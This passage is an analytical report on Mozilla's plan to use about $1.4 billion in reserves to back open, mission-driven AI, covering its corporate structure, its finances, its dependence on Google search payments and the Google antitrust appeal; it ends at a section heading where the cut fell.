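# Mozilla's plan to use its $1.4 billion in reserves to back mission-driven AI

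## Mozilla and its January 2026 announcement

Mozilla is a group of organisations, led by a nonprofit foundation, that makes the Firefox web browser and campaigns for an open internet. It began in 1998 as a project at the browser company Netscape to develop open-source software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and share. The Mozilla Foundation followed in 2003, and for many years the group consisted of little more than the Foundation and the company that makes Firefox. In January 2026 its leaders said they would use about $1.4 billion in reserves, along with Mozilla's brand and staff, to support a "rebel alliance" of companies and nonprofits that would offer an alternative to the largest AI firms.

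Mozilla modeled the plan on its own past, and its slogan for the whole plan is "doing for AI what we did for the web". About 25 years ago, Microsoft's Internet Explorer had 95% of the browser market, which let Microsoft decide how most people saw the web and what developers could build for it. According to *Rewiring Mozilla*, Firefox cut that share to 55% within a few years. Firefox also helped spread open standards, the published technical rules that any browser or website can follow.

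In its annual report, Mozilla drew a slightly different lesson from the same history. It attributed its success to an ecosystem in which openness could thrive, not to "becoming a significant player in the browser market". That is hard to reconcile with the market-share figures. Website owners had a reason to support open standards because a large share of their visitors used Firefox, so the ecosystem probably depended on Firefox's popularity. The AI plan relies on many small organisations, and as of mid-2025 Mozilla thought it had yet to become a player in open-source AI.

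### How a nonprofit owns companies

The Mozilla group has a new holding body and six other organisations, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised Mozilla on its latest reorganisation. Mozilla described the work of the six organisations in its annual report.

| Organisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | Nonprofit parent; runs grants, fellowships and community programmes |
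| Mozilla Corporation | Makes Firefox, which has about 200 million monthly users |
| MZLA Technologies | Makes the email program Thunderbird, which has about 20 million monthly users |
| Mozilla Ventures | Venture fund that buys small stakes in young companies |
| Mozilla.ai | Makes open-source software for developers who build with AI |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Platform for sharing data sets, including the voice recordings of the Common Voice project |

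The Foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it has no shareholders and may not give its profits to private individuals. It may own ordinary companies, which pay tax on their profits, and it must use whatever they pass to it for its charitable purpose.

Mozilla's companies pay money up to the Foundation as dividends and as royalties for the use of names such as Firefox. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla (2025) put the total at $24 million for 2025. Firefox-related income was $658.5 million in 2024, so most of what the browser earns never reaches the Foundation's programmes. Mozilla's statement that its companies "return all profits to our social mission" is therefore most safely read as meaning that no outside owner takes a share. A company can still keep its surplus and spend it on its own product.

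Surman, Mozilla's president, defends the arrangement by pointing to European companies with foundations behind them. In an interview for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*, he cited Lego, Ikea and Bosch, and said that Mozilla had closely studied Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. Its parent foundation gives large research grants while the company sells diabetes treatments. Surman also admitted that people in a browser company, a venture fund and a charity have different incentives and expect different pay, even if they share a mission.

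The law limits how far Mozilla can turn itself into an investor, because it must fund some grants and fellowships as a condition of holding its reserves. In its strategy, Mozilla called its charitable programmes "core to our tax-exempt status" and wrote that they must keep pace with its growing investment returns.

In June 2026, a second nonprofit, named Mozilla.org, began work under the Foundation. Mozilla says the new nonprofit owns the operating subsidiaries and the trademarks, sets long-term strategy and makes investments on the Foundation's behalf. Mozilla compares it to an endowment, a fund invested to support an institution's work over many years. Surman is its president. The Foundation remains the ultimate parent, but the people who decide where the reserves go are now mainly at Mozilla.org.

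### What Mozilla announced

Mozilla announced the plan in its annual report, *State of Mozilla*, published in January 2026, and in an interview Surman gave to the business broadcaster CNBC on 27 January, according to PYMNTS's *Mozilla Recruits Partners to Take on AI Goliaths*.

In the report, Mozilla wrote that it was "focusing our ~$1.4B in reserves, our brand and our people power" on shifting the balance of power in AI, which it believes has tipped toward a handful of big companies. It thinks a growing movement of mission-driven companies and nonprofits can counter them. Mozilla counts open-source developers, "responsible" start-ups, technologists who work in the public interest and itself as members of this movement. It also invests in other members, and by the time of the report it held stakes in more than 50 companies.

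Much of what Mozilla promised for 2026 was work on its own products. It planned an optional "AI Window" in Firefox, a control that switches off all the browser's AI features, a version of Firefox for businesses, and a hosted platform from Mozilla.ai for running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks). It also promised more start-up investments, an expanded Data Collective, and new groups for its incubator, which supports early projects on democracy and public-interest AI.

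Surman was fairly modest about the odds when he spoke to CNBC. *Mozilla Invests $1.4B to Build an AI 'Rebel Alliance'* (Jungco, 2026) reports that he acknowledged Mozilla cannot compete on spending alone. He described the alternative as "a lot of small pieces that add up to that alternative".

Some coverage exaggerated the announcement. The headline on Jungco's article for the technology site eWeek, for example, would lead readers to think that Mozilla is putting $1.4 billion into AI. Mozilla wrote only of "focusing" the money, which does not commit it to an amount or a date. In the same report, Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026 on everything it does, with roughly a fifth of that for AI. Storyboard18, an Indian business outlet, was more accurate when it wrote that Mozilla would deploy "part of" the reserves.

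The strategy supports the same reading. In it, Mozilla described its investments as "backed by" the reserves and decided on the basis of yearly plans from each organisation. It also gave Mozilla Ventures the long-term job of replenishing and ideally growing the reserves, which suggests that it was not about to spend them. Still, Mozilla used a loose verb with the $1.4 billion figure and was probably not very surprised by the headlines.

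### The companies on the other side

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models and sell access to them. Mozilla sees their position as a problem because a few firms are competing to control AI's hardware, software, data and energy together, and whoever controls these will have great power over how billions of people learn and create.

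Mozilla's strategy refers to "Big AI" and "Big Tech" but names neither company, so Mozilla presumably means to oppose more companies than the headlines suggest, and these could include Google and Microsoft. This also makes the browser analogy loose, because Internet Explorer had a single owner and almost the entire market, whereas several well-funded laboratories now compete with one another. Mozilla would reply that the browser was one layer of the internet, while today's companies want all the layers. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who runs Mozilla Corporation, made that argument again in September 2026. Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, quotes him warning that a few "closed-model companies" could end up with the browser, the search engine, the AI model and the services that connect them.

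### Closed, open-weight and open-source AI

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Much of the argument about openness is over who gets a copy of the file and how much they learn about how it was made.

People can use a closed model only through its owner's service, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which Mozilla calls "proprietary", work this way. Access can also depend on governments. In *Mozilla President*, Surman (2026) cited the US government's move to suspend access to Anthropic's Mythos model, a step that had worried governments and companies elsewhere that rely on American technology.

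The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model file for anyone to download and run on their own machines, but may keep the training data and training code private. Mistral, a French company whose models Firefox users can now choose, is an open-weight provider.

Open-source AI requires more: the parameters, the code, and enough information about the training data for anyone to use, study, change and share the system. Pythia, a family of language models from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI (which Mozilla has supported), is an example. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires detailed information about the training data but not always the data itself. Critics object that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without the data.

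Mozilla tends to use "open source AI" and "open models" interchangeably. The difference may hardly matter to a developer who only wants to avoid depending on one supplier, since open weights are enough for that. It matters more for Surman's claim in the same commentary that openness lets anyone "look under the hood", because outsiders can learn rather little from a model's published weights about what went into it.

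The distinction is also relevant to where the models will come from. Mozilla listed among the threats to its strategy that big technology companies and Chinese developers might stop releasing open models, which would leave the strategy "obsolete / outflanked". People could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but these models age quickly, and a movement that builds on other companies' releases needs new ones.

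### The strategy for 2026 to 2028

Mozilla wrote its three-year strategy in June 2025 and published it on 20 November that year. It had spent the previous four years preparing, setting up its first venture fund and an AI laboratory and bringing in many new senior leaders. The strategy's guiding idea comes from an early mission statement, which described Mozilla as a "switchboard" that would help thousands of contributors work together. Mozilla wanted to return to that role instead of trying to write most of the code itself.

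Mozilla divided the work into three pillars. The developer platforms pillar aims to make open-source AI easier to build with. Mozilla argued that innovation can come from everywhere only if independent developers have an open alternative to the big companies' systems. It saw an opening in the "middle layer", the software that connects models to data, tools and each other. It compared the situation to that of Linux in the 1990s, a free operating system that spread once various groups packaged it into versions people could install. Mozilla.ai is meant to be the focal point of this work. Mozilla also wanted to explore ways to train a model across many separate computers, because the current need for vast computing power favours whoever can pay for it.

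For consumer products, Mozilla's reasons combine principle and self-preservation. It expects AI assistants to replace the traditional browser and email program, and it believes that many people will choose an assistant based on trust and control over their data. It also expects search advertising to decline as people put their questions to AI, and search brings in 80% to 85% of its revenue. The strategy acknowledges that people widely see Firefox and Thunderbird as outdated, and that the AI features added so far were "a far cry" from what would change that.

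The case for public-interest AI is that the market fails some languages, communities and public services, which offer too little profit to attract the large companies. Many governments also want "sovereign" AI that they can own and control. Mozilla's hypothesis is that these needs will be met only if governments, philanthropists and public-interest groups pool their resources. Under this pillar, Mozilla also wants the Foundation to build things, starting from data sets such as Common Voice. The Foundation had spent much of its effort on the risks of technology, and outsiders saw it as an advocacy group.

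Mozilla intends the pillars to support each other, with open tools from the developer work going into consumer and public-interest products. This is plausible in theory, but the same document lists a "mixed track record turning ideas into action" and a shortage of AI talent among Mozilla's weaknesses.

### The double bottom line

Mozilla judges each of its organisations and investments on both public mission and financial performance, which it calls the double bottom line. The mission part refers to the Mozilla Manifesto, a list of principles for the internet that include people's ability to shape their own experience online and a balance between commercial profit and public benefit. Financially, Mozilla wants responsible technology companies to succeed in the market and its own income to depend less on search.

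In November 2025, Mozilla's mission test said every Mozilla organisation should build AI that advances the Manifesto. By January 2026, it said all products should offer a genuine choice between trustworthy AI and "no AI at all". The later wording is easier to defend to Firefox users who want nothing to do with AI, but harder to measure.

OMG! Ubuntu (2025), a news site for users of the Linux-based system Ubuntu, read the November version as a demand that every product add AI features that make money. It also doubted that the mission would win if it conflicted with making money, since "you can't pay a CEO in 'mission'". The first complaint is overstated, because Mozilla asked each operating organisation for one flagship AI offering, and its separate revenue target allows for growth from advertising or subscriptions. The doubt about conflicts is better founded, because Mozilla's table of targets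 sets goals for mission and for money but gives no rule for choosing when a product serves one and harms the other.

Because a nonprofit owns Mozilla, no outside shareholder can force it to close a worthy project that loses money. Mozilla says this model lets it "invest patiently". It has much less control over the start-ups in the alliance. It can apply the double bottom line when deciding whether to invest, and it has used side letters, short agreements alongside the main contract, to align itself with founders. With a small stake, it will mostly have to rely on persuasion after investing.

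## What the $1.4 billion consists of and how much goes to AI

Mozilla can be patient because it has savings, which it reports every year in audited accounts. The Foundation prepares these for the whole group, combining what all the Mozilla organisations own and owe and leaving out payments between them. The newest accounts to accompany an annual report are those for 2024, which Mozilla published with its January 2026 report. The auditors signed the 2023 accounts in December 2024, almost a year after the period they cover.

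The figure of about $1.4 billion almost certainly comes from the group's net assets, which were $1,405.5 million at the end of 2024.

### Net assets and spendable money

Net assets are everything an organisation owns minus everything it owes, and Mozilla could not spend all of them. Its $1,405.5 million in net assets included $241.8 million in cash and $1,089.4 million in investments, or $1,331.2 million together. The remaining $74.3 million was its other assets minus its debts.

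The previous year's accounts give an idea of what those other assets are. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2023, the largest was $78.3 million in deferred taxes, which is tax that Mozilla expects to save in later years. Customers, mostly search companies, and grantmakers owed Mozilla another $55.3 million. It also recorded $28.6 million of goodwill, the amount it paid for acquired businesses above the value of their identifiable assets. Mozilla could not readily invest any of these assets in start-ups.

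Mozilla also owed $139.5 million at the end of 2023, about two thirds of it in staff pay and benefits. It listed no loans, so its statement that it has "no debt" is fair if debt means borrowing.

Mozilla has used two figures for its reserves, which may be because its net assets are larger than its financial holdings. In its strategy, Mozilla put reserves at $1.3 billion, which matches its cash and investments at the end of 2024. The $1.4 billion in its annual report matches net assets. Mozilla did not define "reserves" in either document, and the lower figure could also be a year older, since net assets were $1,336.0 million at the end of 2023.

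### What Mozilla could sell quickly

| Part of net assets at the end of 2024 | $ million | Share of total | How soon Mozilla could spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and equivalents | 241.8 | 17.2% | At once |
| Government securities | 369.0 | 26.3% | Within days |
| Equities (company shares) | 217.2 | 15.5% | Usually within days |
| "Alternatives" | 450.6 | 32.1% | Varies, possibly months or longer |
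| Non-marketable investments | 23.9 | 1.7% | Usually years |
| Other investments | 28.7 | 2.0% | Probably within days |
| All other assets, minus debts | 74.3 | 5.3% | Mostly unavailable |

The "other investments" in the table are what remains of the $1,089.4 million after subtracting the named categories. They are probably mutual funds and company bonds, since Mozilla holds both. The last column is an estimate based on the typical characteristics of each type of asset.

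Cash, government securities and equities come to $828.0 million, or 59% of net assets. Mozilla could probably have nearly all of this available to spend within a few weeks. It could sell the government securities with little risk of a bad price. It could sell shares about as fast, but might have to do so when the market is down. Mozilla also needs some of the cash to pay staff and cover other running costs, as it spent about $49 million a month in 2024.

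The largest category, "alternatives", is harder to judge. The term covers almost any investment other than ordinary shares, bonds and cash, such as hedge funds, private loans and property. Mozilla classes its alternatives as marketable, but it values some of its equities and alternatives at "net asset value", which is a fund's own calculation of what each share in it is worth. Investors typically use that method when there is no public market price, and many funds of this kind allow withdrawals only on certain dates. So up to a third of the $1.4 billion could be slow to withdraw. That would matter in an emergency, but much less for a plan that runs over several years, because Mozilla would have time to give notice.

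Donors place almost no limits on the money. At the end of 2023, only $4.9 million of the net assets came with donors' conditions, and Mozilla did not have to keep any of it permanently. Universities, by contrast, often cannot spend the original gifts to their endowments because donors forbid it. Mozilla's leaders could legally use nearly all of the reserves for the Foundation's purposes, so any choice to preserve the money is their own policy.

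### How little was in young technology companies

At the end of 2024, Mozilla's "non-marketable investments" were worth $23.9 million, about 1.7% of its net assets. Of the categories in the accounts, this is the closest to the "rebel alliance" of outside companies. In its accounts, the Mozilla Foundation describes them as direct and indirect investments in "early stage, high growth technology companies", where indirect means through other investors' funds. The description does not mention AI, so the amount in AI companies was probably smaller.

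The value of Mozilla's small stakes has grown slowly, from $15.9 million at the end of 2022 to $21.2 million a year later, and then by only $2.7 million in 2024. Mozilla spent about as much on a single acquisition in 2023, paying $23.1 million net of the cash that came with the business.

The $23.9 million is an estimate of what Mozilla's stakes in start-ups were worth on one day, not the total it has put into them. When Mozilla cannot readily find a fair value for a stake, it records what it paid, lowers this if the company runs into trouble, and otherwise changes it only when someone else buys or sells similar shares. A company that has done well since its last funding round may therefore be worth more than its recorded value. Failed companies will have pulled the total down. The stakes are still likely to be a small share of Mozilla's net assets, since even at three times their recorded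 value they would be about 5%.

Mozilla.ai is also missing from this line. Because Mozilla owns all of it, its staff and computing costs appear in the accounts as the group's own expenses. Mozilla's investments alone therefore don't show how much it spends on AI.

The figure is also nearly two years old. Mozilla reported that its venture fund, which began with $35 million, invested in 10 new companies during 2025 and planned to expand in 2026. If the group already held roughly 40 of its 50 or so stakes at the end of 2024, the average stake was worth about $600,000. Ten more of that size would add $6 million, and the line item would still be around 2% of the reserves.

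### The budget for 2026

In its annual report, Mozilla said it planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, with approximately 80% going to core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird and 20% to "trustworthy, open source AI". That is about $520 million for core products and $130 million for AI.

The $130 million has to cover a lot:

- AI products and features for the public
- tools that help developers find and use open-source AI
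- investments in start-ups
- grants, fellowships and community programmes

Mozilla did not say how it would divide the money among these uses. Stakes in outside companies are probably a small part, since $130 million is more than five times the value of all its non-marketable investments at the end of 2024. Grants are probably small too. Mozilla spent $5.4 million on grants and fellowships in 2022 and $6.4 million in 2023. It also says it has put $125 million into philanthropic programmes since 2020, or more than $20 million a year, but that presumably includes staff and events as well as grants. Most of the AI money therefore likely goes to Mozilla's own engineers, products and computing. This is a guess from older figures, and it would be wrong if Mozilla has sharply increased its start-up investing.

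It is also unclear which spending counts as AI. The planned AI Window in Firefox is both a feature of a core product and a way to give people access to AI. If Mozilla counts it under Firefox, total AI spending will exceed $130 million. If Mozilla counts it under AI, a good part of the $130 million will go to making the browser competitive, which Mozilla would have needed to do anyway. In either case, outside companies and nonprofits will receive less than $130 million.

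Mozilla's figures are also approximate. An AI share of 18% to 22% would be $117 million to $143 million. $130 million is about 9% of the reserves. If Mozilla spent that amount in each of the three years of its strategy, it would spend $390 million on AI by the end of 2028, or about 28% of the $1.4 billion.

### Why spending need not reduce the reserves

The $1.4 billion is the amount Mozilla holds on a particular day, while the $650 million is spending over a year. If income covers the spending, the reserves do not shrink. This happened in 2024, when Mozilla had revenue of $680.4 million and expenses of $588.2 million, and its net assets rose by $69.5 million. Income tax probably accounts for most of the difference between this increase and the $92.2 million surplus.

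| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 593.5 | 653.0 | 680.4 |
| Expenses before income tax | 425.2 | 496.7 | 588.2 |
| Surplus before income tax | 168.3 | 156.3 | 92.2 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 1,197.8 | 1,336.0 | 1,405.5 |

The Mozilla Foundation had net assets of $843.0 million at the end of 2020, according to its 2021 accounts, and they grew by $562.5 million over the next four years. Mozilla's annual report gives a higher figure, "$620M in asset growth since 2020", which probably either refers to total assets, before subtracting debts, or runs to a later date.

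However, the surplus fell by almost half between 2022 and 2024, because expenses rose by 38% and revenue by only 15%. Pay and benefits accounted for over 60% of the 2023 increase in expenses. If revenue in 2026 were the same as in 2024, a budget of $650 million would leave about $30 million before tax. Mozilla could then pay for its AI work without drawing on its reserves, but a moderate cut in what Google pays for its place in Firefox would be enough to change that.

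The comparison with 2024 is a bit rough because Mozilla's 2026 budget includes start-up investments in its "expenditure", while its accounts do not count them as expenses. Buying shares in a start-up only exchanges one asset for another. The true increase in expenses may therefore be slightly smaller than the rise from $588.2 million to $650 million implies.

I would put more weight on another complication, which is that revenue already includes some of what the reserves earn.

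In 2023, Mozilla earned $47.3 million in interest and dividends and $24.1 million in investment gains, for a total of $71.4 million, or 11% of revenue. In 2022, its investment losses exceeded its interest and dividends by $9.7 million. Investment returns can therefore help pay for AI without shrinking the reserves, but the amount varies a lot from year to year.

Mozilla's figure for Firefox-related income probably includes these returns too. That figure was $658.5 million in 2024, which leaves only $21.9 million of the group's revenue for donations and everything else. A portfolio of about $1 billion very likely earned more than that by itself. The returns counted under Firefox would come from savings held by Mozilla Corporation, so the corporation, rather than the charity, probably holds a large part of the reserves.

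### What "deploying" $1.4 billion could mean

Mozilla's documents support the view that it will keep the $1.4 billion as backing for projects that may take years to succeed much better than the view that it will spend the money or invest it in start-ups. Journalists, more than Mozilla, wrote of "deploying" the money, which could mean any of the three, as in eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy*.

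Mozilla does not appear to plan to spend the reserves. It plans to spend less in 2026 than it earned in 2024, and most of that spending is for Firefox and Thunderbird. Its strategy calls the reserves a "corpus", the usual word for the principal of an endowment, and leaves their returns out of its target for income from its companies. Mozilla also expects investment returns to grow, which would be odd if it were about to sell the investments.

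There is even less evidence that Mozilla will put $1.4 billion into start-ups, which would require it to raise its stakes in young companies almost sixtyfold. A tenfold increase, to $239 million, would use only 17% of net assets, and Mozilla has announced nothing of that size. Investing the full amount would also be unwise, because these savings protect a group that depends heavily on one source of income, and investors in young companies usually wait many years to get any money back. Mozilla allows 10 to 12 years for each of its venture funds.

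Mozilla wrote in the strategy that its reserves and its variety of organisations make it "unusually free to bet long-term". The reserves allow a young company such as Mozilla.ai to lose money for several years without needing outside investors. If the company fails, Mozilla takes the loss and Firefox carries on. The reserves also let Mozilla accept a smaller surplus, as it has done since 2022, although its accounts do not show how much of the extra spending was for AI.

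This kind of backing commits Mozilla to fairly little. Mozilla could spend none of the reserves on AI for ten years and still say that they were supporting its AI work. It also cannot promise all of the money to AI, because the reserves have to protect Firefox if search income falls. The reserves do make it easier for Mozilla to spend a fifth of its budget on work that may earn little, which an organisation with no savings and a dependence on Google's payments would find much harder to justify. Outsiders can check only the commitment of $130 million for one year.

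Mozilla might still draw on the principal for a particular acquisition or a new company, since nothing in its strategy rules that out.

### What Mozilla has said since

Mozilla.org has since taken over managing the money. *The web is evolving. So are we*, Mozilla's June 2026 announcement of the change, mentions no amount drawn from the reserves or promised to AI. Mozilla compares Mozilla.org to an endowment, and endowments commonly pay out 4% to 5% of their value each year. At that rate, Mozilla.org could distribute $56 million to $70 million a year, around half of the 2026 AI budget, and might keep the principal intact. Mozilla has not said that it will follow such a rule.

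On its page about the new body, Mozilla adds that Mozilla.org will give the Foundation an annual operating grant and allocate capital to Mozilla's other activities, but it again gives no amounts. The Foundation will still include Mozilla.org in its consolidated accounts, so moving assets between the two will not change the group's total.

If the auditors keep to their usual pace, the 2026 accounts will not come out before late 2027. Those accounts would show a fall in cash and investments that market losses could not explain if Mozilla had drawn on its reserves. If Mozilla had moved heavily into start-ups, its non-marketable investments would be far above $23.9 million.

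## Firefox: Google's payments and the agreement with Mistral

Firefox is free to use, and Google pays for most of it. When someone types a question into Firefox's address bar, the browser sends it to a search engine, which is usually Google because Mozilla makes Google the default. Google sells advertisements next to some of the results and gives Mozilla part of the money. Mozilla records these payments as royalties.

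Royalties came to $498.2 million in 2024, or 73% of the group's revenue. Mozilla's strategy puts search at 80% to 85%, probably because it leaves out investment returns and donations. Google provided about $486 million, or about 86% of Mozilla's revenue from contracts with customers. If all of that was for search, all other search companies together paid Mozilla about $12 million.

Most searches earn no revenue. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), search engines generally show advertisements only when a query suggests the person may want to buy something. Mozilla's income therefore depends more on how often people use Firefox to search for things to buy than on how many searches they make overall.

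### The antitrust case over search payments

The Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over payments of this kind. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the exclusive default on browsers and phones, and Mehta found that these deals closed off roughly half of the search market. They also kept competitors from improving, because search engines improve by learning from what users type and click. On the day of the ruling, Fortune (2024) predicted that critics would stress its "potentially devastating impact on Mozilla".

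Mehta's final judgment of 5 December 2025 spared Mozilla that outcome by letting Google keep paying to be the default. The judgment forbids exclusive deals and makes Google share some of its search data and results with competitors, including certain AI companies. It applies for six years, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Mehta refused to ban the payments because browser and phone makers would lose money, and might then raise prices or let their products get worse, at least in the short term. He acknowledged the drawback that these companies will "stick with Google because it can pay more".

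Both sides appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that Google argued in its opening brief that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it served their users best and would earn them the most money.

The Department of Justice and the states want the court to ban the payments. They rely on a 1961 Supreme Court decision against the chemical company du Pont, which they read as requiring judges to ask first what would restore competition, and to consider harm to other companies only when choosing between remedies that would all work. On this reading, Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without a ban before weighing the losses of companies like Mozilla. The government says he never decided this. It also considers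 the matter urgent because AI chatbots could become serious competitors to Google, and Google could use its profits to hold them back.

Mozilla filed its own brief in August 2026, asking the court to leave the payments alone. According to MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026), Mozilla argued that Mehta's other measures had "effectively redressed the competitive effects of Google's conduct". TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that Mozilla also warned it might have to leave the browser market if the payments stopped, which would give large technology companies more power over the internet.

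The warning about power is reasonable, since Firefox's main competitors belong to Google, Apple and Microsoft. Mozilla's claim about competition in search is weaker, because Mehta himself wrote that not banning the payments "could blunt the effectiveness of the remedies". The case is also awkward for Mozilla, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies while asking a court to let the biggest search company keep paying it.

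The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 21 October 2026, when the Department of Justice filed its final brief. The Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) noted that this court usually rules about a year after a notice of appeal. That would mean a ruling in January 2027, but because the hearing would be in December at the earliest, a decision is more likely to come later in 2027.

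Mozilla could keep receiving Google's payments if Google won the appeal outright or if the court upheld Mehta's judgment. The payments would be at risk if the government won, although the court might then send the question back to Mehta, who could choose a partial ban. Mehta has also left open reconsidering a ban later, so Mozilla could lose the payments even if the appeal's outcome favors it.

### How long Mozilla could last without Google

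Without Google's payments, Mozilla's 2024 revenue would have been about $194 million instead of $680.4 million. Its expenses before tax were $588.2 million, so it would have had a gap of about $394 million. Mozilla ended the year with $1,331.2 million in cash and investments, enough to cover an annual gap of that size for about 3.4 years. Excluding the $450.6 million in "alternatives", which may be slow to sell, the money would last about 2.2 years.

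The result depends a lot on what else changes:

| Assumption | Yearly gap | All cash and investments last | Without "alternatives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google pays nothing, and spending stays at its 2024 level | $394 million | 3.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Google pays nothing, and spending rises to the $650 million planned for 2026 | $456 million | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Google pays nothing, and Mozilla cuts its 2024 spending by a quarter | $247 million | 5.4 years | 3.6 years |
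| Another search company replaces half of Google's money, and spending stays at its 2024 level | $151 million | 8.8 years | 5.8 years |

The basic calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Mozilla would presumably cut costs quickly. It could also sell the default position to another search engine, and Fortune suggested Microsoft's Bing. But Microsoft would probably pay much less. Bing handles about 6% of US searches, compared with nearly 90% for Google, and Mehta found that Google is better at making money from searches.

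In other ways the calculation is too optimistic. The $194 million includes investment returns, which would shrink as Mozilla sold investments to cover its expenses. Mozilla might also have to sell when prices were low, a risk that has grown since the end of 2022. Muhlheim and Plohman, Mozilla's chief financial officer and chief operating officer, write in *Financing an Open Internet* that Mozilla used to keep its reserves only in fixed-income securities that it could sell easily, and now aims for returns above inflation. The new policy earned good returns in 2023, but it makes the value of the reserves less certain in a crisis. The calculation also leaves out the cost of layoffs.

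Mozilla would probably have two to four years after a ban to find new income or become much smaller, although its warning to the court might suggest that it would have to abandon Firefox soon. Giving up on AI would not close the $456 million gap, because the AI budget for 2026 is about $130 million, less than a third of that amount.

### The case for keeping the reserves for Firefox

In January 2026, readers of the technology site Slashdot discussed Mozilla's plan under the headline *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance'* (2026), and several accused Mozilla of neglecting Firefox. One asked whether anybody had a reason to want AI in a browser at all, and another predicted that Mozilla would fold after "bleeding off the reserves". Another reader pointed out in reply that Mozilla had not committed $1.4 billion to AI.

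Slashdot commenters are not a representative sample of Firefox's users, but they tend to be people whose friends and relatives ask them which browser to install. One commenter claimed to have brought Mozilla hundreds of users in the past. If Mozilla annoys these commenters, it may also lose users who follow their advice.

Mozilla's 2026 budget is below what it earned in 2024, so it does not plan to spend down its savings. A better argument for caution is that the reserves are insurance against losing Google's payments, which a court could end as early as 2027. The reserves would cover that loss for only a few years, and if Mozilla moved much of the money into young companies, it could not get it back in time.

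Mozilla answers that search itself is in decline, so protecting Firefox's present income would only delay the problem. Mozilla (2025) wrote in its strategy that it wanted Firefox and Thunderbird to "sustain revenue" and "innovate on monetization", which means finding other ways to make money from them.

Mozilla's royalties have fallen slowly. The Mozilla Foundation recorded $527.6 million in 2021 and $510.4 million in 2022, and the 2024 figure was 5.6% lower than in 2021. The fall is larger after adjusting for inflation. At the time, Mozilla's Muhlheim and Plohman blamed the drop in 2023 mainly on search partnership deals that were not renewed, rather than on AI.

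There is stronger evidence that AI will take searches away than that it already has. Roughly one in three American adults used chatbots in 2024 and one in two in 2026, according to Pew research that Enzor-DeMeo cites in an essay on AI and trust. Mehta found that chatbots connected to a search index do a similar job to search engines when people want information, but have "not eliminated the need" for them. An Apple executive testified that AI companies may threaten Google more in the coming years than its current rivals do. Mozilla's forecast is therefore plausible, but its income from search was falling only gradually up to 2024.

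Even if the forecast is right, Mozilla still has to find something that can replace search, and it has tried before.

| Product | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket | Saved articles to read later | Mozilla bought it in 2017 and closed it in 2025 |
| Hubs | Hosted meetings in virtual reality | Mozilla left the business in its 2024 restructuring |
| Fakespot | Looked for fake reviews on shopping sites | Mozilla bought it in 2023 and closed it in 2025 |
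| Anonym | Measures the results of advertising while protecting personal data | Mozilla bought it in 2024 to build up its advertising income |

Fakespot is the closest precedent for the AI plan. Muhlheim and Plohman listed it among Mozilla's "significant investments" in generative AI. Mozilla spent $23.1 million on an acquisition in 2023, probably Fakespot, and closed Fakespot about two years later. Hubs did not involve AI, but there too Mozilla entered a fashionable market and left when the business did not grow. Pocket lasted longer and brought in some advertising money for several years.

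Anonym is a more direct attempt to address Mozilla's dependence on Google. Mozilla wants it to help create income that does not rely on search, and advertisers already pay for services like Anonym's. It is too early to judge the result. Royalties fell from 86% of group revenue in 2022 to 73% in 2024, but part of that drop probably came from better investment returns.

These failures cost little compared with the reserves. Even a purchase the size of Fakespot is less than 2% of Mozilla's net assets, so Mozilla could afford several more. The greater harm may be the staff time and attention they take up. Muhlheim and Plohman reported a "substantial drop" in Mozilla Corporation's operating earnings in 2023, when its revenue fell while it was paying for social apps, virtual reality and AI products.

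The record is a good reason to keep most of the reserves in assets that Mozilla can sell quickly. It is a weaker reason to stop trying new products, because stopping would leave Mozilla just as dependent on Google. Muhlheim and Plohman wrote that Mozilla keeps enough liquid reserves to "weather economic pressures and seize growth opportunities", but they did not give a minimum for either purpose. A public promise to hold, say, two years of Firefox's costs in cash and government bonds would address much of the criticism.

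### How many people Firefox reaches

Firefox also matters to the AI plan because Mozilla can use it to offer a model directly to people who already use the browser. A start-up with a good model might spend years finding users. Mozilla calls its existing products a "springboard" to push AI in a better direction.

Two figures circulate for Firefox's monthly users, 145 million and about 200 million. Most likely the lower one counts only desktop users, as Mozilla's public usage statistics do, and the higher one adds phones and tablets. That would mean about 55 million mobile users, although some people use Firefox on both desktop and mobile, and the figures may come from different dates. The higher figure is the better guide to Firefox's total reach, while the lower one is more relevant to desktop-only features.

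Firefox has around 3% of the world's browser use, according to *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*, a profile of Mozilla on the business site Faster Than Normal. The profile gives a range of 2.5% to 6%, depending on whether a service counts page visits or tries to count people, and on which websites it covers. Even the highest figure is far below the 30% Firefox once had. The browser can still give a small AI company a large audience, but websites and competitors can ignore it more easily than they could when it challenged Internet Explorer.

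### Smart Window

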